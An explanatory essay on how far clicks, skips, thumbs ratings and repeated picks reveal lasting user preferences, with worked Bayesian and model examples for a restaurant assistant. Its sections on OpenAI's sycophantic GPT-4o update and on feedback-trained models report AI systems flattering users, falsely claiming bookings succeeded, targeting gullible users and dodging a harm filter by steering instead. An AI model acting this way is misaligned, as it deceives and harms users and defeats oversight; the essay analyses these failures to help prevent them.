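Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues report in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* that users disliked half of the content they clicked on in laboratory studies of online news and Spotify listening. For the Spotify result, they cite *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations*, by Wen, Yang and Estrin (2019). If the finding is right, a developer who counted every click as a success would be wrong half the time.

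Wen and colleagues sampled logs from two public datasets, one of Spotify listening sessions and one of ByteDance videos that lasted about ten seconds on average. When they evaluated recommenders, they counted an item as positive if the user finished it and negative if the user skipped it. "Disliked" therefore means skipped, and the logs don't record what listeners thought of the songs.

The Spotify logs are probably the 160 million sessions that Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019) describe in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*. Listeners never clicked many of the tracks in these sessions, which include radio and playlists, where the next song starts by itself. The dataset also has three definitions of a skip, ranging from playing a track very briefly to playing most of it, so the share of "disliked" songs depends on which definition a researcher chooses. Brost and colleagues report that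 only 34 to 35% of tracks were not skipped. But they left out sessions of fewer than ten tracks, and skipping was more common in longer sessions, so the logs probably overstate how often people skip in general.

People also skip songs for reasons other than dislike. *The Skip* (2014), an analysis of listening data, found that people skip nearly half the songs they play, and skip more at weekends and after work, when they have time to pay attention. In the 2019 logs, people were least likely to skip tracks that began because the previous one had ended. Brost and colleagues suggest that people who let the music run are even less likely to skip than people who chose the song. A low skip rate may therefore mean that people aren't listening closely.

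Still, a skip is some evidence of dislike. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) trained a model on data from Pandora, a streaming service that records skips as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model represented each kind of feedback as a vector. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, skips scored 0.82 with thumbs-down and 0.16 with thumbs-up.

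The Spotify study supports the claim that starting something is poor evidence of having wanted it, but not the stronger claim that people disliked half of what they clicked. If the user opens the Thai restaurant's page and goes back after five seconds, the developer should count that as mild evidence against the restaurant, not as a success.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

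Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. For a restaurant assistant, we could imagine that each answer ends with an offer of something else to read, such as a story about the chef. Four numbers describe the session:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
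- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing instead.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net value to the user $S$ are therefore

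$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't do so if $S$ would be negative. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
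| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two versions with eight items per session, though one raises the user's net value from 5 to 8 and the other cuts it to 2. If the platform keeps making its content more tempting because sessions keep getting longer, it will reach ten items per session at $p = 5/6$, where the net value is zero. Any further increase in temptation makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the content that maximises session length always gives the user zero net value.

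The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, so none of this depends on greed. Temptation isn't always harmful in the model, because tempting content can also be better. Suppose each increase in $p$ raises $v$ by the same amount. The user's net value then rises from 5 to about 6.5 at $p = 0.55$, and falls to zero only at about $p = 0.9$. A developer who removed everything tempting would make this user worse off.

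The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real users are in each situation. Its definitions also settle a question that people disagree about. Someone who plans to eat salad but orders a burger may have given in to an impulse or discovered that the plan was a bad one.

### What it costs users to steer the system

Users could try to correct such a system by refusing what tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates what this would take. In his model, the reflective self decides whether to open a recommendation and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The system optimises for total time spent and infers the type of user from what they open.

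Suppose an assistant can answer dinner questions with a gossipy tour of fashionable restaurants or with a short, practical list. The tour holds a user's attention for ten minutes and is worth 8 to them, while the list takes four minutes and is worth 10. If the user opens whatever appears, the assistant gets more attention from tours. Lists get more attention on average only if the user opens every list but fewer than 40% of tours, since 40% of ten minutes is four minutes, and the user gives up something worth 8 each time they refuse a tour.

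If most other users prefer tours, partial refusal may not be enough, because the system starts from the assumption that a new user does too. The user then has to refuse every tour until the system changes its mind. This is worthwhile only if the number of future recommendations the user takes into account, $\tau$, is large enough:

$$\tau > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Here $r_b$ is the value of the better item and $r_a$ the value of the tempting one. In the example, the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations. A user who thinks fewer than five recommendations ahead will judge it best to open every tour, and the system will keep supplying them. If the tour were worth 9, the threshold would double to 10, although the user would lose less from each unwanted tour.

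Shirali also finds that a button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If that nuisance is set at 0.2, the threshold in the example falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button lets users communicate what they want without giving up everything the tempting item offers. In the model, users know what each item is worth to them and the system understands their strategy, so real users probably face a heavier burden.

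Shopifreaks' *TikTok's 'not interested' feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) summarises a Northwestern University study that ran 90 automated accounts on the live TikTok app. Pressing "not interested" reduced unwanted videos by about 84%, compared with 48% for skipping them. But the videos came back unless the account kept pressing the button, and even a brief return to watching them undid the effect. The researchers also thought TikTok had deliberately made the button hard to find.

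### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

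The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are explicit feedback, but like a click they record an immediate reaction. OpenAI considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

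An invented example shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The honest answer still scores 0.2 higher on the main reward, but the difference in thumbs now outweighs that.

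The thumbs reward may not have been the main cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks several of these changes may have contributed. Its account doesn't report results for a version of the model trained without the thumbs reward, which would have isolated that reward's effect.

OpenAI's review process also failed. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training has taught a model to win approval at the user's expense, a test that measures approval will count this as an improvement. OpenAI wrote in a shorter post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had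 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced more extreme versions of this problem the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users were also language models, in most cases Llama-3-8B-Instruct again. The four settings were therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

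In the booking setting, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. A restaurant assistant trained with the same reward could falsely claim to have reserved a table and get a thumbs-up before the user arrives and finds there is no reservation.

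In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues tested whether a few susceptible users were enough to cause harm. They made as few as 2% of the simulated users reward the assistant for encouraging things like drug use, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and to treat the others properly. The susceptible users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the descriptions contained other cues instead. Averages can hide this harm, since 98% of users see nothing wrong. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

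Safeguards during training helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the therapy model's harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

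These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026.

### When ratings rise and outcomes get worse

In an experiment closer to the dinner example, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user had three options and a requirement, such as a gluten-free menu. The chatbot could see the facts about every option, but the user had to ask for them.

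This set-up let the researchers calculate how good the user's choice really was. A choice that failed the requirement scored −1, and choosing nothing scored 0. If the choice met the requirement, its score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price of the option chosen. For example, if the cheapest restaurant with a gluten-free menu costs $20 and the user picks another suitable one for $25, the score is 0.8.

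Training on ratings from the end of the conversation raised users' satisfaction but made their choices worse. In the shopping task, the average score became negative, so users would have done better on average to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the three televisions had it, when none did. Satisfaction also rose and choices also got worse with the restaurant and course chatbots.

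Liang and colleagues explain this as a problem of prediction. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. In symbols, the immediate rating tracks the left-hand quantity below, while the user's interests depend on the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{what the user believes}}[U] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{what is true}}[U]$$

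Here $U$ is the value of what eventually happens to the user. An assistant can raise the left-hand quantity by exaggerating, but exaggerating does not raise the right-hand quantity and may lower it.

The proposed remedy is to delay the rating until after the outcome. A language model simulated what happened next, because waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems. The simulated customer bought the television, found out whether it had 8K resolution, and only then rated the advice. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the quality of the choices, and it made the shopping chatbot more truthful on general tests unrelated to shopping. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by giving misleading advice, because the advice doesn't affect what the simulator reports.

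Most of these results also come from simulated users, although an online study with real participants found improvements in both choices and satisfaction. The tasks suit the method particularly well because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whereas it is much harder to simulate whether someone will enjoy a Thai restaurant. The method might also miss an impulsive pick, since a simulated diner may be delighted with a tasting menu that the real diner can't afford.

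Evidence from real conversations is less controlled. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It compared the share of positive ratings in conversations where the assistant might undermine the user's own grasp of a situation with the share overall. Some transcripts contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant, and the researchers concluded from the ratings that this can happen without the user noticing. But each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. The comparison can show that thumbs ratings may fail to flag the behaviour, but not that they caused it.

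### The case for immediate signals

Developers still have good reasons to use immediate signals, which are cheap and quick to collect and come from the users themselves. Williams and colleagues add that these signals can help an assistant adapt to each user, which an average of annotators' opinions can't do. OpenAI made a similar point in its first post about the rollback, which discussed the limits of one default personality for 500 million weekly users.

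Clicks and purchases also show what people actually do, which surveys may not. Someone might say in a survey that they want healthy restaurants and then happily choose burgers every Friday for years. A developer who overrides those picks on a nutritionist's advice replaces the user's judgment with someone else's, without the user's agreement. The two-selves model doesn't justify this, since it gives authority to the user's reflective self and not to an expert.

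Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on paid annotators' feedback also taught models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. But the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor the deception to that person's weaknesses.

### Waiting for a better signal

A system could wait to see how a pick turned out before learning from it, but *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems* points out that accurate information about purchases arrives after a long delay, which leaves a recommender out of date. The paper instead uses what people do soon after a click to predict whether they will buy. This lets the recommender learn somewhat sooner, but a purchase can itself be impulsive, so the system can still learn to supply things people do not want. A developer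 who wants to detect regret needs to look at later events, such as refunds and cancelled bookings. Even these miss most bad dinners, because people can't return a meal the next day.

Follow-up surveys can cover such cases. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey developed at Meta that asks users whether a piece of content makes them intend to return to the platform. They argue that clicks and likes are too noisy and sparse to measure this. The survey gives users a chance to reflect, but its question serves Meta as much as the user, since people can intend to return to something they'd be better off without. For the restaurant assistant, "Would you go back to this place?" would be a better question than "Would you use this assistant again?"

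Actual return visits have a similar advantage in the two-selves model, where the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But they are a crude signal. In the numerical example, the user keeps coming back while the net value falls from 5 almost to zero, so the developer gets no warning until the user leaves. People may also open a real app on impulse, which the model rules out.

A little explicit feedback can help a developer interpret the many implicit signals. Maghakian and colleagues built a recommender that distinguishes satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied users. It finds reactions that depend strongly on which item the user saw, then uses occasional explicit dislikes to identify the bad ones. An earlier version, which distinguished only between satisfied and unsatisfied users, sometimes optimised for strong reactions that were plainly negative. In simulations, the three-state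 version learned what users liked even though they expressed 80% of their dissatisfaction through skips, which it had to learn to interpret. It still needed some explicit dislikes, so a "not for me" button would be useful even if few people pressed it.

The remaining option is to keep separate safeguards that users' approval can't outweigh, unlike those in Meta's heart experiment and OpenAI's update. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good, and to testing specifically for sycophancy.

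A block works only if someone can detect the problem, and the filter in the booking experiment couldn't always detect it from the conversation alone. Some of the checks a restaurant assistant needs don't require judging the conversation. For example, if the assistant tells a user it has booked a table, the developer can look for the booking in the restaurant's system and withhold the reward if it isn't there, even if the user was pleased.

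## How much one pick says about a lasting preference

A user who picks a Thai restaurant based on accurate information and enjoys the dinner may still have no lasting preference for Thai food. They may only have wanted to eat nearby, please a guest or try something new that evening.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, draw a similar distinction in an equation for film ratings:

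$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is person $i$'s rating of film $m$, $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is how generously the person rates, and $\tau_{im}$ is the match between the person and the film. The noise of the occasion, such as the person's mood and company that evening, is $\varepsilon_{im}$. A recommender can estimate $q_m$ from other people's ratings of the film and $\mu_i$ from the person's ratings of other films. But one rating can't show how much of the remainder is $\tau_{im}$ and how much is $\varepsilon_{im}$. Similarly, one pick can't show whether a person likes Thai food or was influenced by a visiting friend.

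### Bayes' rule for one pick

A developer can calculate how much one pick should count as evidence of a lasting preference. Suppose 20% of users have a lasting taste for Thai food. Suppose also that when the assistant lists five restaurants, one of them Thai, users with that taste pick the Thai one half the time and other users pick it one time in five.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have a lasting taste for Thai food, and 100 of them pick the Thai place. Of the other 800, 160 pick it too. Users with the taste then make 100 of the 260 picks, or 38%, so a user who picks the Thai place still probably doesn't have a lasting taste for Thai food.

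Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pick} \mid \text{taste})}{P(\text{pick} \mid \text{no taste})}$$

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the new odds are 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, a probability of 38%. Each further independent pick multiplies the odds by 2.5 again.

| What the user did | Odds of a lasting taste | Probability |
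|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Picked the Thai place once | 0.63 | 38% |
| Picked it on two independent occasions | 1.56 | 61% |
| Picked it on three independent occasions | 3.91 | 80% |
| Picked it once, after the assistant praised it | 0.31 | 24% |
| Noticed it once and picked something else | 0.16 | 14% |

The assistant's wording can strongly affect picks, so the row with praise assumes that it makes people without a taste for Thai food pick the Thai place 40% of the time. A pick is strong evidence only when people without the taste would rarely make it, and here the likelihood ratio falls to 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Even three such picks would raise the probability only to 33%. If the praise also persuaded people who like Thai food, so that 60% of them picked the Thai place, one pick would raise the probability to 27%.

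The last row matters because profiles often store what users picked and not what they passed over. Suppose the user noticed a Thai restaurant on ten separate evenings and picked it on three of them. The three picks alone would put the probability that the user has the taste at 80%. Including the other seven evenings reduces it to 13%, which is lower than before the assistant had any data, because three picks in ten is closer to the roughly two expected from someone without the taste than to the roughly five expected from someone with it.

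An assistant can use this probability without deciding whether the user likes Thai food. Before the first pick, the user had a 26% chance of choosing the Thai place from such a list. After one pick, the chance for the next list is 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 20%, or about 32%. That increase justifies moving a Thai restaurant up slightly when the options are close, but not filling the list with Thai restaurants.

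### Why several picks on one evening count for less

Multiplying by 2.5 for each pick is valid only if the picks are independent once we know whether the user has the taste. Suppose the user picks the Thai place, finds it full, asks for alternatives and picks two more Thai restaurants. If the user made the first pick because a friend loves Thai food, the same reason explains the other two.

In the extreme case, the user decides once whether to eat Thai food that evening and sticks to the decision. People with a lasting taste for Thai food then make all three picks 50% of the time, and others do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is still 2.5, so three picks give a 38% probability that the user has the taste, the same as one pick. In a milder case, after the first Thai pick, people with the taste make each later one 90% of the time, and others do so 80% of the time. Three picks would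 then give 44%, far below the 80% a developer would get by treating the picks as independent.

The assistant's own response can also make picks less informative. After the first pick, it might list five Thai restaurants, so any second pick will be Thai. Diaz's *On Evaluating Session-Based Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* raises concerns about inferring preferences from logs in which recommendations and choices alternate like this. If the log includes every set of options shown, a developer can recognise picks that the assistant made almost inevitable.

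Picks on different days can also share a cause. Someone who sees a film every Friday may keep choosing the Thai place because it is beside the cinema. Those picks predict next Friday's dinner well but would predict Tuesday's lunch across town poorly. Three Thai picks in different places and different company are better evidence of a taste for Thai food than ten picks made on the way to the cinema.

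### Learning the starting point from other users

The obvious way to estimate the 20% in the example is from other users' picks, but one pick from each user isn't enough. The overall pick rate would also be 26% if nobody had a lasting taste and each user had a 26% chance of picking the Thai place.

A developer can detect the difference from repeated picks. If all users were alike, 6.8% of them would pick the Thai place on two independent occasions. With the numbers in the example, 8.2% would, because people who picked it once are more likely to have the taste. Given enough users and at least three independent occasions for each, the developer can estimate the share of users with the taste and the pick rates of both groups.

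Real users don't divide neatly into two groups, so developers often estimate a pick rate for each person and pull it towards the average. This is called partial pooling. For the Thai place, a suitable formula would be

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{12 \times 0.26 + \text{picks}}{12 + \text{lists}}$$

The estimate gives the 26% average as much weight as twelve lists of the user's own picks. Someone who picked the Thai place from the only list they have seen gets an estimate of 32% instead of 100%. Someone who picked it from 50 of 100 lists gets 47%. The weight of twelve comes from how much users differ in the example. If they differed more, the developer would use a smaller weight, and each user's own picks would outweigh the average after fewer lists.

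A developer can also combine picks made for different purposes. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* compares a single model for all user intents, a separate model for each intent, and a multi-level model, which is a compromise between the two. A restaurant assistant with a separate model for anniversaries would have few picks to learn from, while one with a single model might recommend a quick, cheap meal for an anniversary. The multi-level model starts with what is true of dinners in general and adjusts it as anniversary picks accumulate.

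Puech and colleagues used pooling in their tutoring experiment. Their algorithm, CODuel, starts with no data and gets 24 choices from each simulated student. From completed sessions, it learns a mixture prior, which describes the population as a blend of several typical preference patterns. CODuel uses that prior as its initial estimate for each new student and adjusts the estimate as the student makes choices.

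CODuel describes a student with seven numbers. Six measure how much the student generally likes each teaching style. The seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow a language model's ratings of which styles suit the question. With the seventh number, CODuel can represent a student whose preferences are fixed but who wants a proof for one question and numbered steps for another.

CODuel achieved 54 to 57% of the improvement of a reference method that used the same seven features but chose each student's numbers in hindsight, a good result from so few choices. But each student's preferences stayed fixed during the session and no student came back, so the experiment couldn't test whether a preference inferred one day would still hold a month later.

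An assistant can also use data from other users to guess preferences it has no direct evidence about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (2026) describes a method that learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then uses Bayes' rule to choose informative questions for a new user and predict the rest of their profile. Its answers matched users' stated preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a method based on reinforcement learning, and it needed three to five times fewer interactions. A restaurant assistant could learn that people who want outdoor tables often bring a dog, though guesses based on that pattern would be wrong about many individuals.

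### Short-term profiles, long-term profiles and decay

If a user picks Thai food three times in one evening, that is strong evidence that they want Thai food that evening but weak evidence of a lasting taste for it. A system with one profile has to treat the picks as either a lasting taste or a passing one, so many developers keep two profiles, one for lasting preferences and one for what the user wants now.

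The short-term profile changes with every pick, and the system clears it when the occasion ends. The long-term profile changes slowly and might count each evening only once, however many links the user opens. The assistant can combine the two when it scores a restaurant:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{short-term score} + (1 - a) \times \text{long-term score}$$

At the start of a conversation, $a$ is 0 because the assistant has only the long-term profile to go on. After a pick or two, $a$ might rise to 0.8. On Saturday it returns to 0, and Friday's three Thai picks have moved the long-term profile only slightly.

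Tastes also change, so developers often give older picks less weight in long-term profiles. With exponential decay, a pick's weight halves after each half-life. If the half-life is 90 days, a pick from 180 days ago has a weight of one quarter. In the Bayesian example, the developer can apply this weight by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of one quarter. Since $2.5^{0.25}$ is about 1.26, the 180-day-old pick would raise the probability of a lasting taste from 20% to only 24%.

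Giving older picks less weight discards good evidence if the taste hasn't changed, and no single half-life suits every preference. Someone's picks of restaurants near their old flat stop being useful once they move, but a dislike of coriander can last for decades. A developer could estimate a separate half-life for each kind of preference by checking how well picks of different ages predict recent ones.

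### Personalizing from ten comparisons

Old evidence may matter less because the situation has changed, not because time has passed. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) weight old evidence by how similar its situation is to the current one. For each request, their system, ID-TAP, selects a persona, a short description of how the assistant should write for the user. Each user has 400 candidate personas, all based on that user's history, and the system has ten comparisons to find a good one.

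In each comparison, one answer uses the persona with the highest estimated score. ID-TAP chooses the other persona by minimising

$$\frac{(\text{estimated loss in quality})^2}{\text{expected reduction in uncertainty}}$$

It therefore favours a challenger that looks nearly as good as the current best and whose result would help settle the ranking. A persona gets a high value and rarely appears if it is clearly worse or if its result would give the system little information.

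For a new request, ID-TAP starts with comparison counts from earlier ones, weighted by how similar the requests are and capped at one request's worth in total. Suppose the user has made ten comparisons for each of three earlier requests, and their raw similarities to the new one are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so ID-TAP divides each by 2. The new request starts with the equivalent of 4.5, 3 and 2.5 comparisons, or ten in all. With only one earlier request, at a similarity of 0.3, it would start with three. The cap keeps a long history from overwhelming the user's current choices in these counts, but a separate neural network, which estimates how good each persona is, still trains on the whole history.

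Mao and colleagues compared ID-TAP's final answers with answers that the same language model wrote directly from the request and the user's history, without selecting a persona. Across seven benchmarks, a judge preferred ID-TAP's answers 83.6% of the time on average. Two other bandit methods with the same ten comparisons reached 79.3% and 78.9%, and a method that puts the user's information in the prompt reached 76.1%. The prompt method beat ID-TAP on one benchmark, 88.8% to 84.7%. On text-generation tasks, ID-TAP overtook its strongest competitor after about four comparisons.

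All the feedback was simulated. The simulated user compared each answer with a reference answer written for that person, which is a more consistent standard than most people have in mind. A real user would also have to read up to twenty answers to make ten comparisons before getting the final one. Few people would do that to choose a restaurant, so a dinner assistant would have to spread the comparisons over many evenings, and the user's circumstances would change from one evening to the next.

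### Keeping a measure of uncertainty

A user profile needs counts as well as a pick rate, as Thompson sampling does, because the counts determine how much one new pick should change the rate. If a user has picked Thai from one of two lists, another Thai pick should raise the rate from 50% to 67%, but if they have picked it from 50 of 100 lists, another should barely change it.

Treating a guess about a user's preferences as certain can be worse than having no personal information. Eichelbeck et al. (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, built a system to help people choose rental homes, which used a language model to interview each user and give the system a starting point. When the model set the weights on the user's preferences directly, the system did worse than with a fixed starting point that ignored the interview.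 Using the interviews to build a probabilistic starting point instead led to 25% better accuracy in predicting which of two homes the user preferred. The interviews contained useful information, but the system had to allow for errors by the language model.

When people repeat a choice, a system can also measure how consistent they are. Deezer, a music streaming service, does this in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025). It treats listening to a song as positive and skipping it, usually within 30 seconds, as negative. People replay songs far more than they rewatch films, so Deezer often has several reactions from one person to the same song. If someone plays one song through nine times out of ten and another five times out of ten, their first reaction to the second song was a poor guide to their later ones. People pick restaurants much less often,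 so a developer may wait months for a second reaction to the same place.

### Averaging away the one-off requests

If a user's lasting preferences recur and their momentary reasons vary, averaging over many interactions should bring out the lasting part. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, apply this to the way an assistant writes its answers. Someone might keep asking for missing steps in a derivation without ever stating a general preference for detail. Their method has four steps:

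1. For each past conversation, record the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) for its first answer and for an answer it gave after the user's feedback.
2. Subtract the first set from the second.
3. Average these differences over all the user's conversations.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the model's activations when it answers a new request from that user.

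Any single difference may reflect something specific to that conversation, such as a change of topic or a factual correction. If these one-off parts are unrelated to each other, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. For example, if the one-off part of a typical difference is twice as large as the lasting part, averaging over 16 conversations makes it half as large as the lasting part. It wouldn't shrink this way for someone who spent all 16 conversations planning the same wedding, because their one-off requests would be related.

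UPSHIFT takes one difference from each conversation, however many corrections the user made, so it doesn't count one difficult conversation many times. It also weights all conversations equally, so a preference from a year ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user talked to the assistant about trending topics. A language model given the same profile then compared answers on new topics without knowing which answers were steered. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of a small Qwen3 model from 1364 to 1605 and of a larger one from 1342 to 1592. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Every version tested beat the unsteered model, and control tests indicated that the gains depended on using the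 right user's average and adding it rather than subtracting it.

These results show that averaging over noisy conversations can recover a stable preference when one exists. The simulated users had stable preferences by design, since each kept the same profile in every conversation. A real person may want long explanations at work and short ones at home, and the average of the two might suit neither setting.

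### Which feature of the restaurant mattered?

A user who returns to the same Thai restaurant every week may like its prices or location and not care about Thai food. To learn something that applies to other restaurants, a system has to work out which features led to the user's picks, and one pick rarely shows which feature mattered.

Suppose the list looked like this, with 1 for restaurants that have the feature:

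| Restaurant | Thai | Cheap | Nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizzeria | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramen bar | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steakhouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapas bar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A multinomial logit can compute a restaurant's utility by adding up the weights of its features. If all the weights start at 0, the gradient for a feature is its value for the picked restaurant minus its average over the list. When the user picks the Thai place, "Thai" gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, "cheap" gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and "nearby" gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. "Thai" gets the most credit only because it was the rarest feature on the list. If the steakhouse and the tapas bar had been Thai restaurants, still expensive and far away, "Thai" would have got 0.4 and "cheap" 0.6.

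To learn which feature matters most to the user, the assistant needs to offer the features in different combinations. Suppose Thai food, a low price and a short distance are equally likely to matter most, and the user picks the option with the one that does 80% of the time. The assistant offers an expensive Thai restaurant across town and a cheap pizzeria nearby. If the user picks the Thai restaurant, the probability that Thai food matters most rises from a third to 67%. If they pick the pizzeria, it falls to 11%, but low price and short distance remain equally likely, at 44% each.

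A restaurant can also be popular for reasons that no listed feature covers, such as a very good cook. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, therefore divide utility into the effects of a product's attributes, a term for each item's own appeal, and a pattern of tastes that the model learns across consumers. Including a term for each restaurant makes the model less likely to attribute the popularity of one excellent Thai restaurant to a widespread love of Thai food.

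Estimating one person's weights can take a lot of data. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analyses ratings of 150 jokes by about 11,000 people. The researchers had 70 usable ratings from a typical person, but the estimated weights had a split-half reliability of only 0.26, which means that weights based on one half of a person's ratings agreed poorly with weights based on the other half. Few people will give a restaurant assistant 70 ratings, although humour may be an unusually hard case.

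### What users can add in words

A user can resolve some of this uncertainty by saying why they picked the Thai place. If they say "my friend loves Thai food", they picked it for the friend. If people with and without a lasting taste for Thai food would be about equally likely to pick it for that reason, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability that the user has a lasting taste stays at about 20%. If the user says "I've been craving a good green curry for weeks", that probability should rise well above 38%.

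In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026), Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe compare text with behaviour as evidence of people's preferences. They argue that people have preferences over the features of items, not the items themselves. They test three ways to represent a user: a table of past interactions with items, a free-form text profile of their preferences, and a short table of features that a language model extracts from the profile. The interaction table is the usual input for collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories.

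Predictions from text were much better than collaborative filtering when the system had little history for a user, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The short table of features kept most of the text's predictive value. This is encouraging for attribution because a developer or user can read an entry like "prefers quiet places" and correct it. The earlier paper *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) also found that language models made good use of stated preferences when there was little other data.

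But accurate predictions from a profile don't show that people know why they made a particular choice. Someone whose profile mentions spicy food may pick Thai restaurants mainly because they are cheap, and the profile would still predict the picks. Combining all three representations gave Cruz and colleagues their best results, so behaviour contained some information the text lacked. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) also uses both text and behaviour, letting users ask for what they want in ordinary language while the recommender continues to learn from their engagement.

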